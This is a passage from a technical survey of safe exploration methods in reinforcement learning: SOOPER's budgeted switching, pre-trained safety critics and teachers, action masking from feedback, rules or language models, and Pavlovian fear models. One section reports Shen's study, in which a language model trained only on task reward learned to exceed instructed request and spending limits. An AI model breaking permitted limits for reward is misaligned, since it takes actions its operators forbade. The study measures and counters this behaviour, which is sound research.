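The number of mistakes also depended on which safety policy the agent started with. One pre-trained cart policy led to no mistakes in three runs and another to more than 25. The safety policy was in control at every failure of the cart, so the agent had detected the danger too late. The critics disagreed strongly just before a typical failure, which suggests that they had been trained on few similar states. The physics was the same in both phases, but Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues explain that the goal policy drives the cart into states the safety policy had little reason to visit in training.

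### SOOPER: spending a budget without exceeding it

The most developed method of this kind is SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL), by Wendl and colleagues. It works on the constrained problem, where the expected discounted cost of an episode must stay within a budget d. Its safety prior is a complete policy that is cautious but not very good at the task. A designer can train this policy in a simulator or from recorded data.

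The agent learns a model of its environment from everything it has experienced. The model consists of several neural networks, and the amount by which their predictions differ, σ, measures how uncertain the agent is. For any action, the agent estimates what it would cost to take that action once and then follow the cautious policy for good:

Q_c(s, a) = E[Σ γᵗ(cₜ + λσₜ)]

The term λσ makes the estimate pessimistic by charging for uncertainty as if it were harm. At step t, the agent executes the action its new policy proposes only if

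cost so far + γᵗQ_c(s, a) < d

and otherwise lets the cautious policy act. Both terms on the left are discounted back to the start of the episode.

Suppose a warehouse robot has a budget of 2, γ is 0.9, and the cost of bumping into a shelf depends on how hard it hits.

| Step t | Cost so far | Q_c of the proposed action | γᵗQ_c | Total | Which policy acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.20 | 1.20 | new |
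| 1 | 0.50 | 1.4 | 1.26 | 1.76 | new |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 1.62 | 2.12 | cautious |
| 3 | 0.66 | 1.5 | 1.09 | 1.76 | new |

The robot bumps a shelf on its first step, at a cost of 0.5. At step 2, the new policy proposes a shortcut between two stacks, which would bring the total cost to 2.12. This is over the limit, so the cautious policy takes over. The robot then brushes a shelf at a cost of 0.2, or 0.16 after discounting. At step 3, the new policy's proposal is within the limit again.

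The rule works because each check includes the cost of following the cautious policy from then on. The robot took its action at step 1 only after finding that the total, including this cost, was within the budget. Whatever the new policy proposes at step 2, the robot can still follow the cautious policy at the cost it had allowed for.

The rule also becomes less restrictive as the robot learns. Suppose that 1.2 of the 2.0 predicted for the shortcut was added to allow for uncertainty. If later data reduce this margin to 0.3, Q_c falls to 1.1 and the total to 1.39, so the robot can take the shortcut, which the cautious policy might never have taken.

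### Planning inside the learned model

The new policy learns mostly from trips simulated in the model, where it can break the budget without harming anything. A trip ends as soon as the switching rule would hand over to the cautious policy, and the agent then receives a final reward equal to a low estimate of what the cautious policy would earn from that point. The agent therefore learns to avoid the handover whenever it can earn more by staying within the budget itself. This estimate replaces the penalty that Thomas and colleagues had to choose when they trained on imagined accidents.

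The agent also receives a bonus for uncertain states, so σ counts as a reward when the agent plans where to go, and as a penalty when it decides whether an action is safe enough to execute. The robot therefore seeks out unfamiliar places, but only those that are safe enough to visit under a pessimistic estimate.

On the cart-pole and a simulated race car, costs fell during training with the early endings but stayed high when they were removed, because the new policy then received no signal that it was triggering the handover. In the complete method, the agent relied on the cautious policy less and less as training went on.

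### What the theorems promise

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every episode's policy meets the cost constraint. Here δ accounts for the possibility that the true environment lies outside the model's margins of error, not for the chance of an accident. The constraint applies to the expected cost, so a robot with a budget of 2 can have an unlucky episode that costs 5 without contradicting the theorem.

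A separate theorem bounds regret, the total reward the agent loses over N episodes compared with the best safe policy. Regret grows at most in proportion to Γ^(7/2)√N, where Γ measures how much there is to learn about the environment. If Γ grows slowly enough with N, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. Some earlier methods with safety guarantees began with a phase of pure exploration and guaranteed good performance only at the end.

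These results assume that the noise is Gaussian and independent from step to step, and that the environment responds smoothly to changes in state and action, with known limits on how abrupt and how complicated its behaviour can be. The model's margins of error must also be correct at every stage of learning. Above all, the cautious policy must meet the budget in every environment that the agent initially considers plausible, and its expected cost from any state must be no higher than that of the best safe policy.

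There is no proof that a neural network's margins of error are right, and designers choose λ by experiment instead of using the theorem's formula. The evidence that the method works in practice therefore comes from the tests, though the theorems explain why it should work.

### From simulated robots to a race car

Wendl and colleagues trained cautious policies for five simulated tasks under altered physics, such as a different pole length, and then let the agent continue learning under the true physics. SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout training on all five tasks. On each task, it performed at least as well as any other tested method that also stayed within the budget. The other methods included SAILR, an earlier method with a backup policy, and two standard methods for constrained problems. SOOPER also met the constraint on a version of the cart-pole where the agent saw only camera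 images, and on a Safety Gym task where the cautious policy was learned from two million recorded steps.

In the hardware test, a small remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal behind three tyres, making 60 control decisions per second. Its cautious policy came from a simulator. After training on the real track, the car earned about twice the cautious policy's reward, and the average cost over five runs stayed within the budget throughout. The cost of hitting a tyre depended on the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle touch used less of the budget than a crash. SOOPER also worked when the cautious policy came from 25,000 recorded steps on the real car, or about ten minutes of driving.

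A further experiment shows that the prior helps with learning as well as safety. The robot had to find a goal half the size of the one it had trained on. With a hand-written backup that only braked, it stayed safe but learned more slowly than with SOOPER's prior. When the new policy started from scratch, it failed to learn the task in 200 episodes, even with a good cautious policy to fall back on.

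### When the place of training misleads

All these methods assume that what was dangerous in training is dangerous in use, and in much the same way.

| Method | What the agent brings along | What has to carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Safety critic | estimates of failure | the states, and how actions lead to failure |
| Recovery RL | a critic and a recovery policy | the accidents in the recordings |
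| Instinct network | a second policy that blends in | how hazards look to the sensors |
| Safe guide | a policy trained without a task | the cost of each action |
| SOOPER | a cautious policy | a real environment among those considered plausible |

Suppose the island robot has a cautious policy that takes ten steps along the shore, and its budget allows a 5% chance of drowning per trip. In the simulator, the designer varied the chance of slipping into the water from 0.1% to 0.5% per step. At 0.5%, the robot drowns on 4.9% of trips, just within the budget. But the real shore is wet, and the robot slips on 2% of its steps, so under the same policy it drowns on 18% of trips. SOOPER's model would learn about the slipping from real trips, and the estimated risk of drowning would rise for every action. The switching rule would then reject all the new policy's proposals and run the cautious policy,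 because it has no other fallback, even though the cautious policy also exceeds the budget.

Disagreement between networks doesn't always reveal such a change. It is a good indicator that a state is unfamiliar, so Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues suggest adding it to their switching rule. But if the robot's sensors can't distinguish wet ground from dry, the wet shore produces familiar readings, and all the networks will make the same wrong prediction until the robot has slipped often enough to correct them.

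The tests so far mostly involve gaps between training and deployment that the designers had allowed for. SOOPER's cautious policies trained on a range of physical conditions, with a penalty wherever the outcome depended on those conditions. Wendl and colleagues tried one disturbance absent from this training, adding random errors of up to 0.25 to actions that ranged from −1 to 1. SOOPER still stayed within the budget, which they attribute to cautious policies with a large enough safety margin. They report no test in which the cautious policy itself was unsafe. Srinivasan and colleagues increased the friction under their walking robot's feet after pre-training, and the critic still helped. Their theorem doesn't cover this case, because the critic estimates the risk of failure under the old friction.

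Grbic and Risi assume that the hazards stay the same from task to task. Their instinct still worked when hazards were in new positions because the sensors detected them in the same way, whereas the domain prior did worse when the walls moved. The instinct couldn't react to a new kind of hazard that the sensors didn't detect. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the guide has the same limit and may give no useful information about safety if the costs or the typical course of an episode change.

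In *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) start from this problem in self-driving cars that change lanes on a motorway. They warn that a teacher trained in one traffic environment can slow learning in another by recommending actions that are safe but inefficient or that don't suit the new traffic. Their own teacher resembles the safe guide. It learns in a simpler motorway environment, where it is rewarded only for moving.

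The teacher takes over only when the current safety cost exceeds a threshold, which the agent adjusts according to the student's recent record. The student also learns to value the actions the teacher favours, but this influence weakens as the student becomes safer. When the student learns from steps the teacher took, it gives less weight to those that fit poorly with its own policy.

The cost depends on the time gap to nearby cars, so it can rise before a crash. If the designer wants a gap of two seconds, a car going 20 metres per second with 20 metres of clear road has a gap of one second and a cost of 0.5. The teacher can therefore step in early, unlike a guide that waits for the first violation on the island.

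Compared with PPO-Lagrangian, the method reduced the crash ratio by 75% and raised the average speed by 6.9%. This shows that a regulated teacher can help in traffic it didn't train on. The comparison is weaker evidence about what happens when the teacher is wrong, because PPO-Lagrangian has no teacher.

The regulation could even increase the harm done by a bad teacher. In both this method and the safe guide, higher costs give the teacher more influence, on the assumption that the student caused them. For example, a teacher trained in light traffic might brake whenever another car is near. In heavy traffic, this braking would shorten the time gap to the car behind and raise the cost, because Huang and colleagues count gaps to cars behind as well as ahead. The rule would then leave the teacher in control.

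## Ruling out actions with feedback, rules or a language model

A pre-trained critic or teacher learns which actions are dangerous from accidents that happened elsewhere. Other information about bad actions is easier to get. A machine may signal that it has rejected a command, a designer may know the rules of a puzzle, and a language model may predict that sleeping won't help an agent mine iron. The agent can turn this information into a mask, which marks each action as allowed or not allowed when the agent chooses.

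### Removing an action only when the evidence is strong

*Learn What Not to Learn* (Zahavy, Haroush and colleagues, 2018) presents action elimination, a method for text games, where the player types commands. Nineteen verbs and 62 objects give more than a thousand two-word commands, and most make no sense in any given place. If the player tries to climb a tree where there is none, the game replies that there are no trees to climb. The method converts such replies into an elimination signal, which is 1 for a useless command and 0 otherwise.

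An agent could learn the same thing from reward alone, but very slowly. A command that changes nothing delays the agent by one step, so its value is γ times the value of the best command. With γ at 0.99, the two values differ by 1%. Zahavy and colleagues calculate from a known lower bound that telling them apart could take on the order of ten billion samples per useless command. The elimination signal arrives immediately, so the agent can learn it without working out long-term consequences.

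A second network, trained alongside the Q-network, predicts the signal. Its last layer supplies a list of features φ(s) for each state. For each action, the agent then fits a linear model to the signals it has received (a linear contextual bandit, in the usual terminology). It removes an action only if

predicted signal − √(β φ(s)ᵀ V⁻¹ φ(s)) > ℓ

The matrix V summarises the states in which the agent has already tried the action, so the square root is large in unfamiliar states and shrinks as the agent tries the action in similar ones. The experiments used β = 0.5 and a cut-off ℓ of 0.6. In the simplest case, there is a single feature that always equals 1, the regularisation constant is 1, and every attempt at the action fails.

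| Failed attempts | Predicted signal | Margin | Difference | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | no |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | no |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.40 | no |
| 6 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.59 | no |
| 7 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.63 | yes |

This is much more careful than the domain prior's below-average rule. The agent also excludes removed actions from its greedy choices and from the maximum in the Q-learning update, whereas the domain prior applies only to random steps.

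Zahavy and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never removes a valid action and Q-learning still converges. They also bound the number of times the agent tries each invalid action. The proof assumes that the expected signal is a linear function of the features and that β follows a formula that grows slowly with experience. The experiments use learned features and fix β at 0.5, so the guarantees don't cover them.

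### What the text games showed

The main test was Zork, an adventure game from the late 1970s with a maximum score of 350. In a small part of the game, where the player has to find a troll, the agent chose from 215 commands. It learned much faster than a plain DQN and did about as well as an agent given only the 35 relevant commands.

In the full game, with 131 commands taken from a walkthrough, the agent scored 39 after a million steps and 44 after two million. An earlier agent with about 150 commands had scored 13.5. With 1,227 commands the new agent reached 16, and more training didn't help.

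These scores are now of historical interest. A year later, *Comprehensible Context-driven Text Game Playing* (2019) reported a score of 40 after a million steps using a DQN without action elimination, so a better network could make up for the lack of elimination. The earlier study's own comparison with plain DQN is better evidence that elimination speeds up learning.

### Lowering a value instead of removing the action

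Many industrial machines already reject hazardous commands. A robot's motor controller, for example, may ignore a command that would overheat the motor. *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Seurin, Preux and Pietquin, 2019) points out that Q-learning learns almost nothing from such a rejection. The robot stays where it is and receives no reward, so the forbidden action ends up with the value of the best action multiplied by the discount factor γ.

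Their method keeps every action available but adds a term to the training loss. When the machine has rejected an action, this term pushes that action's Q-value below that of the worst valid action in the same state, by a margin of 0.1. The agent has usually tried only one action in a given state, so a second network estimates which of the others are valid.

They tested this in a maze with rooms of five colours and 15 actions, of which only three worked in each room. A plain DQN reached the exit 20% of the time. It usually failed because it had learned the right actions for one room and kept repeating forbidden ones elsewhere. The new agent made far fewer forbidden choices and learned a near-optimal policy. Plain DQN solved a small text game with 46 commands in about half of its runs, and the new method did better.

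Seurin and colleagues argue that an agent can recover from mistakes more easily if it lowers the values of bad actions instead of removing them. If it wrongly removes a valid action, it collects no more data on that action and the mistake can last. If it only lowers the action's value, a random step will eventually try the action again. But random steps also repeat the truly forbidden actions. In the maze, 12 of the 15 actions fail in any room, so a random step picks a forbidden action 80% of the time, however low its value is. This is acceptable only when a controller stops forbidden actions before they do damage.

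A penalty in the reward has the same weakness, since the agent must keep trying invalid actions to receive it. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) compares penalties with masking. Masking continued to work as the number of invalid actions grew, while agents with a penalty sometimes struggled to find even their first reward. Agents trained with a mask still behaved usefully after the researchers removed it, but they may not have been safe, since masking had kept them from learning what the forbidden actions do.

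### Useless actions and dangerous ones

Most of this work aims at speed, and a method that saves time on useless actions may do little to prevent harmful ones. Seven failed attempts to climb an absent tree only waste seven turns, but under the same settings the island robot would fall into the water seven times before the agent ruled out the step south. If the features treated all cells with water to the south alike, the agent would rule out that step along the whole southern shore, but only after those seven falls.

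The elimination signal also marks the wrong actions for safe exploration. It marks commands that Zork rejects, which may be harmless, and misses dangerous commands that Zork accepts. For example, Zork accepts the commands that lead the player to the troll, which may kill the player. Those commands can also be necessary, since finding the troll is the goal of one of the quests.

Removing useless actions can make exploration more dangerous. In another of the Zork tests, the agent had nine basic commands and 200 for taking objects. Suppose one of the basic commands is lethal in some state. A random choice among all 209 picks it 0.5% of the time. If the agent has eliminated 180 of the harmless commands for taking objects, the risk per random step rises to 3.4%, about seven times as high. The agent finds its goal sooner, so it may take fewer random steps, but exploration is safer overall only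 if that reduction outweighs the higher risk per step.

### Learning to apply known rules

If the designer already knows the rules, the agent only has to learn how to apply them to what it observes. *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Dastani and Wang, 2026) uses Sudoku as an example. The rule is that a number can't go into a row or column that already contains it, but the agent sees only pictures of handwritten digits. After each move, it learns whether the move broke a rule. A network learns to read the board from these yes-or-no labels, and the algorithm then masks every move the rules forbid.

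On a 5 by 5 picture Sudoku, Han and colleagues' agent broke a rule in 2.5% of its training episodes, compared with 53.7% for an earlier method that learned a softer mask and 100% for PPO and PPO-Lagrangian. When trained on a single bad move, their method lowered the probability of four related moves, while PPO-Lagrangian lowered only the probability of that move.

The comparison favours the method that is given the rules, and the tests were all puzzles in which a mistake does no damage. Most violations occurred at the start of training, when the mask is least accurate because the network cannot yet read the board. For a physical robot, the designer would have to train that network beforehand.

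### Masks from a language model

A language model can supply knowledge that nobody has written down as rules. *Keep CALM and Explore* (Yao, Rao and colleagues, 2020) trained one on records of people playing text games. The model proposes a short list of sensible commands, and a reinforcement learning agent picks one. On games the language model had not seen in training, this raised the average score by 69% over the previous best method.

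Later work uses general-purpose models. In *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested an action pruner in Craftax-Classic, a survival game with 17 actions and 22 achievements, from collecting wood to mining a diamond. A planner written by a language model gives the agent up to three goals at a time. For each new goal, the language model DeepSeek-V3 lists the relevant actions. For "mine iron" it lists the four moves and the general-purpose action "do", and for "sleep" it lists only sleeping. The agent stores these lists, so it queries the model only once per goal. It allows any action relevant to at least one current goal.

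The language model can be wrong, so the strength of the mask changes over time. At each step, every masked action has a probability ξ of being available anyway. Training starts with ξ at 1, which means no mask. Over the first 40% of training, ξ falls smoothly to 0, where the mask is strict, and over the next 40% it rises back to 1. The agent acts freely for the final 20%. While the mask is loose, the agent can discover that a masked action is useful and learn to take it.

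The table gives the average score over five runs, which combines the success rates on all 22 achievements.

| Version | After 5 million steps | After 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Mask that tightens and loosens | 33.8 | 43.9 |
| Mask that is always strict | 34.2 | 38.5 |
| No mask | 30.9 | 40.0 |

The strict mask helped early on but ended up slightly worse than no mask. Qi and colleagues attribute this to relying too heavily on the language model, which can leave the agent stuck with a mediocre policy.

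This schedule would be backwards as a safety prior, because the mask is off at the start, when the agent needs the most protection. The mask also depends only on the goals, not on the agent's surroundings. The game contains lava, but nearly every goal allows all four moves, so the mask can't keep the agent out of the lava. If sleeping were the only goal, a strict mask would stop the agent from moving away from a zombie.

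Bad advice can also affect the policy after the guidance ends. In *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making* (2025), a language model recommended single actions to an agent defending a simulated computer network. The agent learned faster early in training, but it became extremely confident in one action, which made its later learning unstable. The researchers thought that a probability for every action would have worked better than a single recommendation, but producing one required too much computation. *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models are still used less often to write masks than to write rewards. Its method generates both together so that the mask can respond when a subtask fails.

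### Writing the allowed moves into the prompt

When the agent is a language model, the designer can state the mask in words. *VAM* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for chess. The prompt describes the position and lists the allowed moves. The model can still answer with a move that isn't on the list, but it receives a fixed penalty and the attempt ends.

They trained the model with GRPO, which samples a group of answers to the same prompt and rewards each one relative to the group's average. If all eight answers are the same move, none is better than average and the model learns nothing. So when the best move, according to the chess engine Stockfish, was not among the eight answers, the researchers removed the moves already tried from the list and prompted the model again, for up to four rounds.

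They trained models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on 100,000 positions and tested them on 10,000 puzzles. At both sizes, the changing list led to more correct answers than plain GRPO with the same number of samples. The smaller model trained with the list beat the larger one trained without it. The method also led to better moves in complete games against Stockfish.

The experiment removes a move from this list once the model has proposed it, even if the move is good, so it tests variety rather than harm. It is relevant to safety because the prohibition is part of the prompt and can differ between prompts. The method needs a complete list of actions and an exact check of the answer, which chess provides and many other problems don't.

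### The same operation under two permissions

A domain prior is meant to identify actions that are bad in every task, but some actions are acceptable only with permission, even though their physical effect is always the same. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) studies such actions in simulated office work. In one type of task, a language model has to complete computing jobs, either locally or by sending requests to an outside service. Its instructions limit how many requests it may send, but the service keeps working beyond that limit. The reward measures only the work done, including work from requests over the limit.

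Undesirability computed from this reward doesn't reveal the problem, because an extra request earns just as much reward with permission as without. Penalising violations in the source tasks would help only if the state included the permission. Otherwise the same entry in the table would be good in some tasks and bad in others, like the room that was the delivery robot's goal half the time. If the state includes the permission, "send another request with the allowance used up" is bad in every task. The agent then has to recognise that situation in instructions it hasn't seen before.

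Shen selected tasks that the agent could complete within the rules, but where some violation earned more than any permitted plan. Shen then trained two versions of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. One received only the task reward. The other lost 1 point if it broke a rule at any time during the attempt, even if it corrected the violation later. In one task, the best permitted plan earned 0.87 and a violation earned 0.91, so a penalty of 1 was more than enough to cancel the advantage of breaking the rule.

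For the test, Shen gave each model 24 new tasks twice under a tight limit and twice under a generous one.

| | Before training | Task reward only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight limit: attempts with a violation | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Tight limit: work done (maximum 1) | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Generous limit: attempts that lawfully used the extra requests | 68.8% | 100% | 93.8% |
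| Generous limit: work done | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

Training on the task reward made the model more capable and much less obedient. The model trained with the penalty used the extra allowance in 93.8% of attempts when it had permission, so the penalty had not simply taught it to send few requests. In the terms used for safety priors, this model had few missed dangers and few false alarms on the same action.

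The model can learn to commit violations even when most training tasks don't reward them. When a quarter of the training tasks rewarded violations, the model trained on task reward alone committed profitable violations in 97.9% of its tight-limit attempts after 128 updates.

### How far the training carried over

Shen also tested the models on rules and tasks that they hadn't trained on. The table shows the share of attempts with at least one violation.

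| New situation | Before training | Task reward only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate request limit for each account | 34% | 81% | 16% |
| Rules about evidence that change midway | 33% | 47% | 11% |
| Changing evidence rules and changing permissions | 58% | 55% | 44% |
| Spending limits, after training only on software repair | 63% | 74% | 63% |

In the second row, for example, the model has a valid test report for a finished product when the owner revises the testing rule. The product is still correct, but the model has to renew the report before publishing. Training on limits to requests and spending made the model more likely to renew it, although nothing in that training involved reports.

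The benefit shrank as the new tasks became more complicated or less like the old ones. Shen mostly compares the penalised model with the one trained on task reward alone, which makes the transfer look larger than a comparison with the starting model does. In the last row, the penalised model broke the spending rules exactly as often as the starting model, though it committed somewhat fewer violations that benefited it (27% against 32%).

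The penalty was also less effective when it was added late. Shen took a model that had already learned to break the rules and trained it further, either on the task reward alone or with the penalty. On the request tasks, the model broke a rule in 44 of 48 attempts after further training on the task reward alone, and in 34 after further training with the penalty.

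## Fear learning in humans as a parallel safety system

Like reinforcement learning agents, animals have to explore environments that can be dangerous. Two kinds of learning help them do this. In instrumental learning, an animal learns which of its actions lead to which outcomes. In Pavlovian learning, it learns that a cue predicts an outcome regardless of what the animal does, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a sound meant food. A cue that predicts pain triggers a defensive reaction such as freezing or pulling back.

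Yamamori and Robinson (2023), in *Computational perspectives on human fear and anxiety*, describe this reaction as efficient, because the animal only has to remember that a situation is dangerous, not learn how each possible action would turn out. But the reaction is hard to suppress when safety depends on doing something else, especially for people with pathological anxiety.

*Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* (Mahajan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a separate fear system helps an agent explore, and whether that system's influence should stay constant or fade as the agent learns. The paper's model, Pavlovian avoidance learning, trains two learners on the same experience, like the two tables of the island robot.

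### Two learners and one weight

The instrumental learner uses ordinary Q-learning on the full reward R, positive or negative. The Pavlovian learner receives only the punishment:

p = −min(R, 0)

A reward of −0.1 gives a p of 0.1, and any positive reward gives 0. From this signal it learns a fear value for each state:

V_p(s) ← V_p(s) + α [ p + γV_p(s′) − V_p(s) ]

V_p(s) estimates how much discounted pain will follow from state s if the agent keeps behaving as it does now. Rewards don't enter this equation, so a large reward can't offset the pain in this estimate.

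The two learners meet when the agent chooses an action. Each action gets a propensity ρ, which depends on whether it is a withdrawal action:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − ω) Q(s, a) + ω V_p(s) for withdrawal actions

ρ(s, a) = (1 − ω) Q(s, a) for all others

The agent then picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(ρ/τ), where a higher temperature τ makes its choices more random. The weight ω runs from 0, where fear has no influence on the choice, to 1, where only fear does. Fear here changes only which actions the agent tries, and therefore what it can learn about, whereas intrinsic fear subtracts a penalty from the values the agent learns.

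In the flexible version of the model, ω depends on how surprising recent outcomes have been. The agent keeps a running average Ω of the size of the Q-learner's temporal-difference error δ, ignoring its sign, and scales it:

Ω ← (1 − α_Ω α) Ω + α_Ω α |δ|

ω = min(κΩ, 1)

α_Ω sets how quickly the average moves, and κ converts the average into a weight. Psychologists call Ω the Pearce-Hall associability, after a theory in which surprise speeds up learning. Mahajan and Seymour compare it with a method by Gehring and Precup, which keeps a similar average for every state and action and adds a bonus for predictable actions. The fear model instead uses surprise to set how much influence a separate controller has.

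### A robot at the edge of the rocks

Suppose a robot is at the edge of a rock field where it has often damaged its wheels. It can cross or withdraw. Its Q-values are 0.3 for crossing and 0.1 for withdrawing, its fear value is 0.4, and τ is 0.1.

| Weight ω | Propensity to cross | Propensity to withdraw | Chance of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 80% |
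| 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 27% |
| 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 3% |

The robot's knowledge is the same in every row. Fear simply outweighs the better Q-value once ω exceeds a third.

A big enough reward can still outweigh fear. At an ω of 0.5, the robot prefers to cross whenever the value of crossing exceeds that of withdrawing by more than 0.4, however bad the worst accident is. A reviewer of the paper objected that the model is therefore not safe in any strict sense. The reviewer suggested ruling out dangerous options at a fixed threshold instead, which would work more like a mask.

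### No fear, fixed fear and flexible fear

Mahajan and colleagues compared these versions in a grid where reaching the goal adds 1 to the reward and each painful cell subtracts 0.1. The agent slips sideways on 10% of its moves. They measured total pain and total steps over 1,000 episodes and averaged the results over ten runs.

Raising the fixed fear weight to as much as 0.5 reduced pain but increased the number of steps to the goal. At 0.9 the agent had a lot of pain and took many steps, because it rarely headed for the goal and an episode ended only when it got there. The flexible agent had almost as little pain as the agent with a weight of 0.5 and needed far fewer steps. Its weight was higher early in training and settled at 0.42. The weight didn't fall to zero because the random sideways moves kept producing surprises.

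This comparison favours the flexible agent because Mahajan and colleagues searched for the best α_Ω and κ in each environment but tested only three fixed weights, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. A fixed weight near 0.42 might have performed closer to the flexible agent. They claim only that some settings ease the trade-off.

Mahajan and colleagues also gave the agent its withdrawal actions in advance, by training it in the same grid with punishments only. The pain totals leave out this training. They treat it as a stand-in for evolution, which is reasonable for an animal. But a robot's designer would need a source for those actions, just as the domain prior needs solved tasks.

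Other simulations show how a constant bias changes what the agent learns. In a T-shaped maze, the left arm held a reward of 0.1 and the right arm a reward of 1, behind cells that inflicted at least 0.5 in pain. After discounting, the right arm was slightly better, and an agent without fear chose the two about equally often. As the bias's fixed weight increased, the value of the large reward spread to fewer cells, because the agent seldom entered the right arm. Mahajan and colleagues regard forgoing the large reward as a way to limit losses, but if pain and reward are interchangeable, as the maze's scoring assumes, forgoing it is a worse choice.

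In a grid with three routes that differed in how painful they were, a fixed fear weight of up to 0.7 made the agent safer. At higher weights, both pain and the number of steps could increase. The agent kept to pain-free cells while it searched for the goal, but the longer search gave it more chances to slip into painful ones.

### Fear that lasts too long or fades too soon

A strong fixed bias is hard to correct because it limits learning and overrides what is learned. Suppose the owner of the robot at the rocks builds a charging station on the far side, so that crossing is now worth 1. If the fear value stays at 0.4 and ω at 0.9, the robot crosses only three or four times in a hundred visits. With a learning rate of 0.1, this raises its estimate for crossing from 0.3 to about 0.5. A robot with ω at 0.1 would cross more than 80 times and learn the value almost exactly. Even with the correct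 estimate, the first robot would cross on only 6% of its visits.

Mahajan and colleagues found this rigidity when they moved the goal of their first grid halfway through training. The agent with a fixed weight of 0.5 adapted poorly, while the flexible agent found the new goal efficiently. In a simulation of chronic pain, an agent started in a painful place and could either move to a goal or keep still. With constant fear, it often failed to leave, so its caution led to more pain. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that some anxiety and chronic pain may come from a failure to reduce fear when the world becomes predictable. Treatment would then aim to help patients adjust their fear more flexibly, for instance by teaching them to tell what they can control from what they can't.

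A bias that fades has the opposite weakness, because Ω measures how well the agent predicts outcomes, and a dangerous place can be predictable for a while. In the first grid, α was 0.1 and α_Ω was 0.6, so each step without a surprise lowers ω by 6%. If ω starts at 0.5, seven such steps make the robot slightly more likely to cross than withdraw, and 26 steps bring ω down to 0.1. If one crossing in a hundred wrecks the robot, there is a 77% chance that 26 crossings in a row go well. The equation as written has a single Ω for the whole environment, so steps without a surprise lower ω even when they happen far from the rocks.

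The fear value can also fade without new evidence. Rewards can't erase it, but successful avoidance can, because the update uses whatever step the robot takes. Each painless withdrawal to a safe cell lowers the value by a tenth, so ten withdrawals reduce V_p from 0.4 to 0.14, though the robot has learned nothing new about crossing.

Fear can also come too late. As with intrinsic fear, the agent had no extra protection before its first accident, because Ω and all the fear values started at zero. With the first grid's κ of 6.5, a first painful step raises ω only to 0.039. If the agent's first surprise is reaching the goal, ω rises to 0.39, because good and bad surprises count equally in the average. A high temperature weakens the bias further. When τ is at its starting value of 1 and four actions have equal value, even full fear of a state with a V_p of 0.1 raises the chance of the one withdrawal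 action only from 25% to 27%.

A designer could reduce these problems by starting Ω high, keeping a separate average for each state, and letting Ω fall only when the agent has tried the feared action. Each attempt would carry some risk. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025), which adds a learned fear signal to another reinforcement learning agent, advises against using such methods in critical infrastructure because a badly set threshold could lead the agent to take unwanted risks.

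### Touching a virtual jellyfish

To find out whether people adjust their fear in this way, Mahajan and colleagues tested 28 healthy adults in virtual reality. On each of 240 trials, a jellyfish appeared and took on one of four colours. The participant had about two seconds to touch it or pull their hand back, and then received either a painful electric shock or nothing. Nobody told the participants what the colours meant.

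| Jellyfish | Best response, first half | Best response, second half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | touch | touch |
| 2 | withdraw | withdraw |
| 3 | none, shocks are random | touch |
| 4 | none, shocks are random | withdraw |

When one response was best, it prevented the shock 80% of the time, and the wrong response led to a shock 80% of the time. The random shocks came on half of the trials. A Pavlovian bias should make people withdraw from jellyfish they ought to touch, and the flexible model predicts that this bias weakens as outcomes become more certain.

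Participants received 89 shocks on average, compared with an expected 120 for guessing and 66 for someone who knew the rules from the start, so they had learned a good deal. But direct measures of withdrawal bias, in choices and reaction times, showed no statistically significant effect. Movement also spoiled the recordings of brain activity and skin conductance, so these couldn't provide separate evidence of fear.

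Support for flexible fear comes from fitting four models to participants' behaviour. The scores below are leave-one-out information criteria, which estimate how well a model predicts data it was not fitted to, with lower scores being better.

| Model | Choices only | Choices and reaction times |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental learning | 8,202 | 12,539 |
| With a constant preference for one response | 7,960 | 12,303 |
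| With fixed fear as well | 7,948 | 12,296 |
| With flexible fear instead | 7,864 | 12,206 |

A constant preference, which for most participants was for touching, improved the score for choices by about 240 points. Fixed fear added only 12 more, and making the fear flexible added a further 84. The fitted weight ω declined over the trials, as it had in the grid.

*Controllability governs the balance between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection* (Dorfman and Gershman, 2019) found that the Pavlovian tendency to act in pursuit of a reward was stronger when people had less control over the reward. The later jellyfish experiment extends this idea to punishment.

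Still, the better fit may have other causes. Uncertainty only ever decreased in this experiment, so a bias that wears off with practice could produce much the same pattern. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter test would also include jellyfish that become less predictable. The flexible model has another advantage because it multiplies the instrumental values by 1 − ω. As ω falls, those values count for more and choices become more consistent. People usually do become more consistent as they learn a task, but none of the other three models allows for this. A model with fixed fear and a falling temperature would show how much of the 84 points comes from fear.

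### From people to machines

The experiment supports flexible fear as a description of how participants behaved in this task, but it can't show that the scheme is a good way to build a safe agent. The task offered no reward apart from avoiding shocks, so participants never had to trade safety against reaching a goal, and the shocks were at a level they had agreed to tolerate. All the evidence that flexible fear improves that trade-off comes from the simulations.

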